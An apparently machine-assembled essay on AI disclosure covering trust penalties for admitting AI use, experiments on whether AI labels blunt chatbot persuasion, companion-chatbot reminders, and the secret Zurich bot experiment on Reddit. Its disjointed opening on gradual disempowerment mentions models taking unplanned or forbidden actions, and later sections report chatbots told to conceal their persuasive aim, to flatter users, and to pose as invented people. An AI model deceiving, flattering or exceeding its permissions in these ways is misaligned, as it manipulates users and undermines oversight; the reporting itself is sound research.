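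Many people who worry about AI prefer slow progress to a sudden leap. Slow progress lets developers study a weak system before they build a dangerous one, lets regulators see which projects are heading for trouble, and gives the public practice in adapting. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, because the models then could not act or deceive well enough to be worth studying as a threat.

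*The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that gradual adaptation will not keep people in control. It generalises from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's AI was sentient. In its account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and they keep dismissing it after the technology has improved. A machine's claim to have feelings is a turning point in science fiction, but real chatbots made that claim while they were probably just imitating people, and developers responded by instructing them not to make it.

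The events of 2026 count against the strongest form of this worry. Although society had heard about rogue AI for decades, executives still responded to the Hugging Face attack, despite strong commercial reasons to ignore it. But their response was modest. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* notes that four companies had reported models taking unplanned or forbidden actions since July, so far without significant consequences, and the companies kept releasing stronger models.

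A hack is an unusually good warning because it happens at a specific time to a specific victim. Before the first nuclear test, which was an obvious time to check, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A council that replaces its officials with AI over twenty years never reaches an obvious time to check whether people are losing control. The early signs may even be encouraging. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

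Practice with AI has a similar limit. People have slowly learned to distrust spam and some kinds of online propaganda, and they should learn more as they spend time with AI. But someone who uses a reliable calculator for years stops checking its answers, which is reasonable until it starts making rare mistakes. Employees who approve good AI advice every day get better at using AI but lose some of their ability to work without it.

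The worry that gradual adaptation will not keep people in control would be supported by a change that people accept at each step but would have refused if they had seen all of it at the start. Getting used to something is not evidence of harm. People got used to cash machines, and few of them regret it.

### Choosing to keep human roles

Kulveit and colleagues may underrate deliberate choice. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, though it was a democracy before it found oil. Both examples suggest that political rights can survive when a state needs a group's labour or taxes less, at least where the rights came first. They are imperfect tests, since retired people have working relatives and Norway still taxes its workers.

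A rule that binds all competitors can also stop them from pushing one another into choices they would rather avoid. California's AB 1609 requires every large company it covers to offer a human agent, so none can gain an advantage by closing its telephone line. This works for broadband, which a foreign company can't easily supply from abroad under looser rules. It works less well for software or weapons, where the competitor may be in another country.

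*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Voters, courts or an economic slump could interrupt that advance. The delays of 2026 show that companies can also interrupt it themselves, if only for weeks.

Disclosure may help societies track AI's overall influence as well as its use in individual cases. Kulveit and colleagues want societies to measure AI's share of economic output, of widely read or watched material and of major decisions, which is impossible without knowing where AI was used. A legislature that wanted to limit AI's overall share would need these measurements first. Machine-readable marks could let researchers estimate how much published material comes from AI, and companies could report how many complaints they settle without a person.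 Article 50 requires no such count, and a label does not show whether AI helped a person do a job or replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues list that distinction as an open research question.

The four views part on these questions:

- Do people who admit to using AI lose trust or esteem, and does that penalty fade as use spreads?
- Does knowing that something is AI protect people from its influence?
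- Can people or software reliably identify AI-made content and AI agents?
- Where do people draw the line between acceptable and creepy uses, and does it move as they get used to AI?
- Does a required human decision-maker keep people in control, or merely approve what the system recommends?
- Can rules keep pace with what AI systems are able to do?

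## Whether people who admit using AI are penalised, and whether the penalty fades

The customer service agent who polished her apology with AI can tell the customer or keep quiet. If she tells the customer, who then thinks less of her for it, she has suffered a *disclosure penalty*, a loss of trust or esteem from admitting AI use. The size of this penalty matters both to people who want disclosure and to people who want norms to settle through use, because workers who expect a penalty may keep quiet.

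*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the size of the drop in three settings. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when they disclosed it.

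Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to *legitimacy*, people's sense that a way of working is proper and fits what they expect of the role. Three of the thirteen experiments tested this explanation and supported it. In a University of Arizona article for general readers, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they wrote that people still expect human effort in writing, thinking and innovating, so work looks less legitimate when its author draws attention to the AI's part in it. *Algorithm aversion*, people's general reluctance to rely on software, did not fully explain the penalty. Better models would remove the penalty if distrust of the software were its only cause, but a penalty that comes from ideas about proper work could persist until those ideas change.

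Trust still fell when people used softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, although a legislature might have hoped that people would be judged less for a notice they had to give.

Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use, for instance with a detector. Schilke and Reimann conclude that honesty may be the better policy, but that depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting AI use lowers the customer's trust in the agent by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 30. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds. Schilke and Reimann also suggest that people might comply with a mandatory disclosure rule if an organisation enforced it strictly with tools such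 as AI detectors, which assumes that the detectors work.

### How much a notice reveals

The amount of detail in a notice may also affect the penalty. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave readers short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. All readers began with articles that had no notice. Some then read articles with a one-line notice about AI use, and the others read articles with a longer notice that described what AI had done, confirmed human review and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, for a total of up to 15 points.

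For lifestyle articles, average trust was 9.9 with no notice, 10.2 with a one-line notice and 9.2 with a detailed notice. The drop with the detailed notice was statistically significant. For political articles, average trust was between 10.6 and 10.7 in all three conditions. Prajod and colleagues also asked whether readers would subscribe to the fictional outlet. 50% said they would after articles with no notice, 44% after one-line notices and 28% after detailed notices, although the difference between no notice and detailed notices fell just short of statistical significance.

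Prajod and colleagues recruited only 40 people around a research campus and dropped six who had not noticed or read a notice. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so some of the decline could reflect boredom or growing suspicion. The result still agrees with Schilke and Reimann's finding that reassuring people about human review does not restore trust.

About two thirds of the readers still preferred the detailed notice, even though that kind of information lowered their trust. Of the eleven who preferred one line, eight wanted a way to get more detail if they were interested. This is not contradictory, because a reader who learns that software drafted most of an article may have good reason to rely on it less, and the notice is meant to help her decide how much to rely on it. A penalty is unfair when people mark down work that is just as good, or a person who took just as much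 care.

### Paying to punish AI users

Giving someone a low rating is free. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would spend their own money to act on their disapproval of such users. They first paid players to count emojis in five grids, for example frogs scattered among pieces of broccoli, with a bonus of 20p for each correct count. Some players could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right because the researchers had selected grids that the model had counted correctly.

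They then gave 40p each to 491 other people, chosen to represent the UK population. Each person could keep the money or spend it on destroying the bonuses of players who had got all five grids right. Each penny spent destroyed 5p of a player's £1 bonus, and the person who spent it gained nothing.

On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of a player who had used the model for all five grids, which cost them about 7p. They destroyed about 10% if the player could have used the model but never did, the same as for players who had no access to a model. The share rose with each additional use, from 14% for one grid to 18% for two, 25% for three and 30% for four. A minority did much of the punishing, and half of the participants destroyed no more than a fifth of the heaviest user's bonus.

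Some players had to report their own use, and being honest did not protect them well. Those who claimed never to have used the model lost 11.5% of their bonus, compared with 9.7% for players whose non-use the participants could verify. The gap is small but statistically significant, and it suggests that once AI is available, people suspect even those who truthfully say they didn't use it. Players who admitted using the model for every grid lost 32%, slightly less than those whom the researchers had observed doing so.

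Counting emojis only tests effort, so a player who used the model may have looked like a cheat, even though the rules allowed it. The customer who was charged twice mainly wants her money back and may care less about how hard the agent worked on her apology. Niszczota and Grützner also gave players no option to stay silent, which is probably what most people who hide AI use do.

### Programmers who use AI every day

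Software engineers are a good group in which to see whether the penalty fades, because they routinely review one another's work and many use AI heavily. A study by Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) found that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated colleagues who had used AI as 9% less competent. The average rating was 0.31 standard deviations lower (*d* = −0.31), between the usual benchmarks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (*d* = −0.46). Among adopters, who made up 41% of the engineers, *d* was −0.02.

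Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, summarise that study and report their own at Microsoft, where AI use was close to universal. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Each piece came with a short description that ended by saying either that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been used. Its fictional author was either at the most junior engineering level or a principal engineer, a senior rank. Butler and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so different reviewers saw the same code with and without the AI label.

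The AI label made no significant difference. Its effect on ratings of the author's competence was *d* = −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. That excludes a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company but not a small one. The junior title lowered competence ratings by 0.18 standard deviations for identical code, so the study could detect a bias. Of the engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code and 81% used it to review code. They rated their comfort with disclosing AI use in writing code at about 6.2 out of 7.

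The evidence comes from one company, Microsoft, where four of the seven researchers worked. The researchers did not publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Microsoft sells AI coding assistants and was running the study, and participants emailed their results to a study coordinator, so some may have been reluctant to mark a colleague down for using AI.

Butler and colleagues did not check whether each engineer had noticed the AI label. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 reviews with written feedback mentioned AI when the label was present, compared with 7 of 236 when it was absent. But the label was one sentence in the description, while the author's title also appeared at the top of the page, beside a name and picture. An engineer who skimmed the description could easily have missed the label and still seen the title. If some did, the study would understate a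 penalty that applies only when people read the label.

The comparison group may also have shrunk the estimate. Authors without the AI label explicitly stated that they had used no AI, the kind of claim that drew slight suspicion in Niszczota and Grützner's game. If the engineers doubted some of those claims, the two groups would have looked more alike.

The average may also hide differences between authors. Gai, Hou and Tu found that the penalty depended on the author's gender, and warned that mandatory disclosure could harm marginalised groups. Butler and colleagues gave their fictional authors gender-neutral names and pictures, so their result cannot show whether women at Microsoft face a penalty that men do not.

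### Whether using AI changes how people judge it

The split at the Chinese company allows a rough estimate of how the average penalty changes as AI spreads, by weighting each group's penalty by its share of the reviewers. With 41% adopters, the average is 0.41 × −0.02 plus 0.59 × −0.46, or about −0.28. This is close to the −0.31 that Gai, Hou and Tu reported, though the two need not match exactly because effect sizes from separate groups don't combine this simply. With 98% adopters, roughly the share at Microsoft, the average is about −0.03, close to what Butler and colleagues found there.

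This arithmetic is only an illustration, and it assumes that people who start using AI will judge others as the early adopters did. They may not, since the early adopters might have taken up AI because they already judged its users mildly, rather than becoming milder by using it. An engineer who considers AI a lazy shortcut and starts using it only when her manager insists also counts as an adopter, but she may still think less of a colleague who relies on it.

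| Share of reviewers who use AI | Average penalty (*d*) if new users come to judge as early adopters did | Average penalty (*d*) if new users keep their old judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 70% | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| 98% | −0.03 | −0.28 |

The result at Microsoft rules out the right-hand column for those engineers. It does not show that they changed their minds, because nobody measured their judgments before they started using AI. Microsoft may never have employed many people who objected to AI. Measuring the same reviewers before and after they start using AI would settle the question, ideally at a company that decides at random who gets the tool first.

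Niszczota and Grützner's experiment gives indirect evidence on whether the penalty fades. People who regularly used language models increased their punishment less steeply as players relied more on the model. Knowing a lot about language models or liking technology made no such difference. The analysis was exploratory, and people had chosen how much to use AI, so it has the same weakness as the comparison of adopters with non-adopters.

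Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different*, avoided that weakness by assigning the norm at random. Participants imagined being a new employee at a consulting firm who could ask either a senior analyst or an AI tool for help with a report. They read which option people at the firm usually chose, which one the employee chose, and that the client was disappointed. Participants felt more regret when the employee had chosen AI, but the difference was smaller if AI was the usual choice at the firm. Whether the employee had learned the norm from colleagues or from a manager made no significant difference. The experiment covered only an imagined case, and it did not measure whether the norm affects how harshly people judge others for using AI.

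Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, found that trust fell even among people who used AI often and knew it well, and that favourable attitudes to technology reduced the penalty without eliminating it. Butler and colleagues interpret this as a forecast that the penalty will last as AI spreads. Schilke and Reimann themselves wrote that this is unclear, and they thought a workplace that treats AI use as normal could soften the penalty.

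Both sets of results could be right, because the people judging were in different positions. The engineers used AI for the same kind of work they were reviewing, and they could judge the code by reading it. A student who uses ChatGPT every day can't check a grade in the same way, and may feel that her professor owed her his attention. If this explains the difference, the penalty will fade soonest between colleagues who do the same job and last longest where people pay for someone's personal judgment. None of these studies tested this directly.

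It is harder to forecast whether the penalty will fade because what people disclose changes as AI becomes more capable. Microsoft's label described code as written with AI assistance by a human author, who remained responsible for it. In a study by Huang and colleagues from before large language models, engineers more often rejected code changes labelled as the work of a machine alone. Engineers who are used to AI assistance might react the same way on learning that an agent did the whole task. Schilke and Reimann argue, however, that people trust an AI system working alone more than a person who discloses using one for the same task, because shared work makes it unclear who is responsible. On that view, people would trust fully automated work more than the mixture of human and machine work that most people now produce.

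### Who says so when nobody asks

The penalty for admitting AI use matters less if few people admit it. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers who find work through online platforms. Only 12% routinely told clients up front that they used AI, while 39% would disclose it only if a client asked. Another 22% mentioned it with reassurances, such as that they had used AI only to save time and had made the decisions themselves. For 20% it depended on the project, and 7% would not disclose it at all.

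Most of those who kept quiet thought that mentioning AI to the client was unnecessary or even awkward, like telling a boss which program they used to send email. Some feared losing contracts, but since fear was not the reason for most, removing the penalty would not by itself make them speak up.

In surveys of 100 freelancers and 145 clients, 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being prompted, but fewer than 9% of freelancers said they would. Nearly two thirds of freelancers believed that clients could usually spot AI use, and some took a client's silence as approval. Clients, however, rated their own ability to spot it only slightly above the midpoint of a five-point scale.

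Written policies did not fully resolve disagreements about disclosure. Hwang and colleagues showed 100 other freelancers the policies that clients had written. When clients allowed AI for some tasks, about half of the freelancers thought they still had to disclose using it, though most of those clients considered this unnecessary. Clients who banned AI expected freelancers who broke the ban to tell them, but freelancers often reasoned that this would only confirm their misconduct. A ban can therefore leave an employer knowing less about how people work than permission would. Vague wording also caused disagreement, since both sides accepted the distinction between minor and major tasks but differed on whether an email to a customer was minor or major.

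Students have stronger reasons to fear admitting AI use, because a teacher who suspects cheating can fail them. Du and He (2026), in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use*, surveyed 546 students in China and interviewed 22 of them. Students who worried more about negative judgment were less willing to disclose (a standardised coefficient of −0.31), and those who felt safe to speak openly were more willing (0.48). Students felt safer when they saw the rules as fair and teachers as supportive. The survey recorded intentions only once, so it can't show that the worry caused the reluctance or that students act as they say they would.

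One student interviewed said they would disclose using AI to check grammar or organise ideas but would hesitate if it had contributed more to the writing. Others waited to see whether the teacher approved of AI. If many students do the same, teachers will hear more about minor uses of AI than major ones, and students will disclose less to teachers who disapprove of it.

At work, people's willingness to disclose AI use seems to depend on their colleagues and on stigma, and often has little to do with pride in the result. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (August 2026), Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own work and one that did not. One respondent was proud of the work but thought they would have to be careful about admitting they had used AI. Another never told people that AI had helped with their emails. Some would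 tell colleagues but not clients. A lecturer felt the opposite pressure, and kept quiet about a failed experiment with AI because their colleagues were "in love with AI" and would hear nothing against it.

Only 52 people completed the survey, most of them heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common any of this is. It does suggest that a norm in favour of AI may lead people to hide their failures with it. Their teams will then know as little about AI's limits as they would if people hid their use of it.

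### Rules for authors, programmers and lawyers

Professions that want to know about AI use increasingly write rules requiring disclosure instead of relying on people to volunteer it. Scientific journals were early to set rules on AI, refusing to accept ChatGPT as an author. The ACM, a society of computer scientists that publishes many of the field's conference papers, allows authors to use AI tools but requires them to disclose it, and recommends doing so in the acknowledgements. According to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026), existing policies generally require disclosure for anything beyond help with language but offer limited guidance on what to write.

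Few authors seem to comply with journals' rules on disclosing AI use. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 articles in medical education journals, of which about 2.5% included a statement about AI use. In a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, 81% said they had used AI in some part of their research. Comparing the two figures overstates the gap, because they come from different groups and the survey included uses that no journal asks about. But even if only one article in five used AI in a way that required a statement, only about one in eight of those articles would have included one.

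Disclosing AI use is riskier when few authors do it. A disclosure statement would not single anyone out if every article carried one, but when one in forty does, readers may take its author for an exception, even though many other authors also used AI.

Authors may leave out disclosure statements because they fear readers' judgment, but they also forget how they used AI. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote stories and developed ideas with or without AI. A week later, participants often could not tell which ideas had been their own, and they made the most errors when they had worked together with the AI. A research paper takes months, so an author who writes the statement at the end may unintentionally omit much of what the AI did.

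Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form, DAISY, that takes authors through the possible uses of AI and drafts a disclosure statement for them. In a trial with 31 academics, statements written with the form were more complete and on average 127 characters longer than those written without it. Authors felt no less comfortable with these statements, although they revealed more. The form makes disclosure easier and helps authors remember how they used AI, but it can't change what a reviewer thinks of that use. The trial also involved only people who had agreed to write a statement, not those who leave it out.

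Claude Code and some other AI coding agents now add a line to the record of each change naming the AI as a co-author, according to Butler and colleagues, so programmers can disclose AI use without any effort. An engineer who wants to hide the AI's part must delete the line or change the setting, whereas a researcher can hide it by not mentioning it. Such defaults could make disclosure normal without convincing anyone that it is safe. However, the line reveals little about how much the AI contributed, and code without it may still have been written with AI. Butler and colleagues also caution that reviewers may react differently to the line than to the sentence in their experiment.

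Open-source projects, whose volunteers accept code from strangers, have adopted different rules on AI. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools in April 2024. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, decided in 2025 to accept such contributions if the contributors disclose their use of AI. No one can reliably count the contributors who ignore either rule. The experience of freelancers whose clients banned AI suggests that contributors who do use it will be less likely to tell Gentoo, though Gentoo may accept this if the ban deters most people from using AI.

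Courts have more power to punish than journals or software projects. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He objected particularly to their standing by the cases after the court had questioned them. Their experience fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that people exposed for using AI are penalised more than those who disclose it, though giving the court false information would have damaged the lawyers even without AI. Also in 2023, a federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human had checked its output. The federal appeals court for the region proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024.

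There are no good figures on how many lawyers comply with such orders. Most breaches that come to light involve invented citations, which an opponent can discover by looking up the case. A lawyer who uses AI, checks every citation and says nothing will probably never be caught. Lawyers had a duty to verify what they file long before ChatGPT, and it applies whether or not they disclose how they wrote it. For a judge who mainly needs to know that the cited cases exist, that duty is more useful than a statement about AI. The customer with the polished apology has no similar way to check whether the agent meant it.

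## Whether knowing that something is AI protects people

Disclosure laws assume that a customer who knows she is dealing with AI can protect herself by questioning what it tells her, asking for a person or ending the conversation. People who want bans doubt that knowing is enough. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) that a system can deceive users even when they know it isn't human, because people naturally infer a mind behind anything that can talk.

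Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same AI-made content and telling only some people that AI made it. If knowing this protects people, those who were told should change their minds less.

### Labels on written arguments

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans one message each. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

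The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. This gain differed by 0.11 points between messages with an AI label and messages with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It was about one point smaller with an AI label than with a human label, also not a statistically significant difference. The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

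The study could have missed an effect of up to two points, about a fifth of the average gain. Older participants did gain about three points less under the AI label than under the human one. The messages were also full of facts and expert opinion, which persuade people regardless of who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more where AI writes personal, human-sounding appeals.

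Older experiments gave a more mixed picture. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive if they carried an AI label. In another, people thought an adviser less competent once they learned it was AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. People can therefore think less of a source and still be influenced by it, so ratings are a poor guide to whether a label protects anyone.

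### Labels on chatbots

Unlike a written message, a chatbot can answer objections as they come up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In conversations about UK policies, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did. After 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, it was still 4.1 points ahead. In another experiment, people who talked with AI gave Save the Children almost 15p more of a £1 bonus than people who talked with professional fundraisers.

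AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and in messages of about 50 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

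Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or to AI, so their experiments can't show whether knowing would have helped. They do suggest that a reader who sees a notice would still have to sort true claims from false ones while new ones keep arriving.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the notice in late July 2026, the week before Article 50 took effect. They told 1,500 British adults that a campaign wanted to talk with them about a policy, then connected them to a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and hide that aim. About a third saw no notice. Another third saw the EU's label for AI-generated content on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. The remaining third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions.

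Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. After adjusting for differences between policies, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out the label having an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it.

The label may not have given people any new information. When asked afterwards whom they had talked to, 98% to 99% of people in every group said an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who had seen no notice falsely remembered one. But this can't fully explain why the label failed, because a label also failed in a study by Gallegos and colleagues, where many people would not otherwise have known that AI wrote the message. Among readers in that study who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

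Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so their experiment could not measure how many voters at home would close the window as soon as the banner appeared.

### Notices that reveal a purpose

Participants who also saw the chatbot's instructions changed their minds half as much, by 6.3 points. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. These participants argued back more in their heads, felt colder towards the chatbot and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The AI label alone did not make people judge the campaign more harshly.

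Participants read the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to conceal its goal. That order may have put people off more than the goal did, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not separate the two effects. An honest campaign would have no such order to disclose, so a plain notice such as "this chatbot is trying to win your support for the new bypass" might protect people less. The effect could also fade once such notices become common.

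*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a shopping experiment. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did. When the researchers told another group in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled each of those "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, a drop that was not statistically significant.

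Many readers who saw the labels still could not say afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted. At the end, all participants could swap their book for a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. After this, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in every group that had used a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the labels all along.

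The campaign's notice described what the chatbot was meant to do to the reader, while "Sponsored" described the book. Readers also risk little by choosing a sponsored novel, so they may have noticed the label and not minded. A law requiring chatbots to disclose their purpose would need careful wording, and someone would have to check the disclosures, because a company could misstate a chatbot's purpose as easily as hide it.

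Warnings may work least well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being. Both lowered trust slightly (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18) and made people a little less inclined to use the chatbot again, but left them about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise.

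Small benefits are still possible. The researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and for the warning about agreement the confidence intervals reached 0.19 for people's certainty that they were right and 0.17 for their willingness to make amends. Any gain is much smaller than the one from revealing the campaign's purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers should also change how the models behave, for example by having them ask questions before taking sides.

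### Reminders in companion chatbots

A person can subscribe to a companion chatbot knowing that it is software and still stay up late talking to it. All twelve state laws on companion chatbots nevertheless require a notice that the chatbot is AI, and New York requires the provider to repeat it every three hours. The reasoning is that people will grow less attached if they keep remembering that the chatbot cannot feel anything.

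In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University disputed that knowing something is AI protects people. They pointed to several studies in which people became strongly attached to a companion they knew was not human. Knowing may even encourage attachment. People confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone, human or not, makes them feel closer. A user interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) found it easier to talk to the companion app Replika because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you".

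Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminding people that a chatbot isn't a person could do harm. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel lonelier after a reminder, and the two researchers fear that in extreme cases reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) raises a similar concern, that chatbots may deepen teenagers' isolation by turning them away with a standard, impersonal message.

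This argument rests on what is known about attachment, and neither author has tested reminders. Settling the question would take a trial comparing companion users who get regular reminders for several months with users who get none, and no such trial seems to exist. The closest is an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which kept a banner on screen throughout the conversation. No version of the banner changed how understood or cared for people felt, but each person had only one conversation.

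Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. The participants recognised the risks but kept using the companions. They tried to limit their use, put up with stigma and resigned themselves to losing privacy. The researchers recruited from online communities devoted to AI companions, so the sample would tend to miss people who had heeded a warning and left.

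A notice at the start still makes sense for people who might not know they are talking to an AI, such as small children. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and they expect less harm in conversations that are not emotionally intense. They want research on when to pause reminders and, according to Michigan State University (2026), on how best to word them. New York's three-hour timer runs regardless of what is being discussed, so a reminder may appear while a user is describing his wife's funeral.

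### Side effects of labels

Labels could also mislead people about unlabelled content. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. AI labels might similarly lead readers to assume that any content without a label was made by a person.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI writes 500 of the 1,000 posts on a forum and 400 of those are labelled. AI also wrote 100 of the 600 unlabelled posts, so a reader who assumes that a person wrote an unlabelled post is right five times out of six. But those 100 posts probably include most of the ones meant to deceive her. Labelling therefore makes her judgments more accurate on average, but it also makes her easier to fool when it matters most.

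If a reader wrongly assumes that a human wrote a message, the harm to her depends on whether the author's identity would have affected her judgment. For fact-based arguments the mistake may hardly matter, because readers in a study by Gallegos and colleagues were not significantly more persuaded when they thought a human expert had written the message.

Customers may also leave once a bot identifies itself. In a 2019 study, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient human sellers. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. The loss may be smaller today, since the chatbots of 2019 followed tight scripts and customers are now far more used to AI.

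Advertisements with an AI label also do worse, though not by nearly as much. *Transparency Without Trust*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, reports an experiment in which people in the United States, Britain and Germany saw the same product advertisement, and half were told that the picture was AI-generated. That half rated it lower, especially on emotional appeal, and were less inclined to click for more information, though the effect was small. In a second experiment, Germans who saw six advertisements with an AI label were less willing to buy the products than those who saw them with a "human-generated" label. Some of that gap may be because the "human-generated" label made people more willing to buy.

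A company loses out when a customer hangs up after learning that she is talking to an AI, but hanging up may be exactly the protection that a disclosure law is meant to give her. She might miss a good offer, but she has made the choice herself. The experiments on persuasion mostly kept people in the conversation, so they could not measure whether a label would make people leave. A label may affect whether people start talking to an AI more than it affects what they believe once they have.

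### The Reddit experiment

Users of r/ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". In April 2025 the moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running AI accounts there without telling anyone. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every thirteen comments.

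404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another bot searched users' profiles so that replies could appeal to them personally. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers' draft claimed the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers later decided not to publish, so the claim never went through peer review. Some users doubted that everyone the bots had argued with was human.

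The moderators wrote of the secret AI experiment on Reddit, "We think this was wrong." 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit's top lawyer called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and said the company was considering legal action. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher had received a warning. The university then promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such research.

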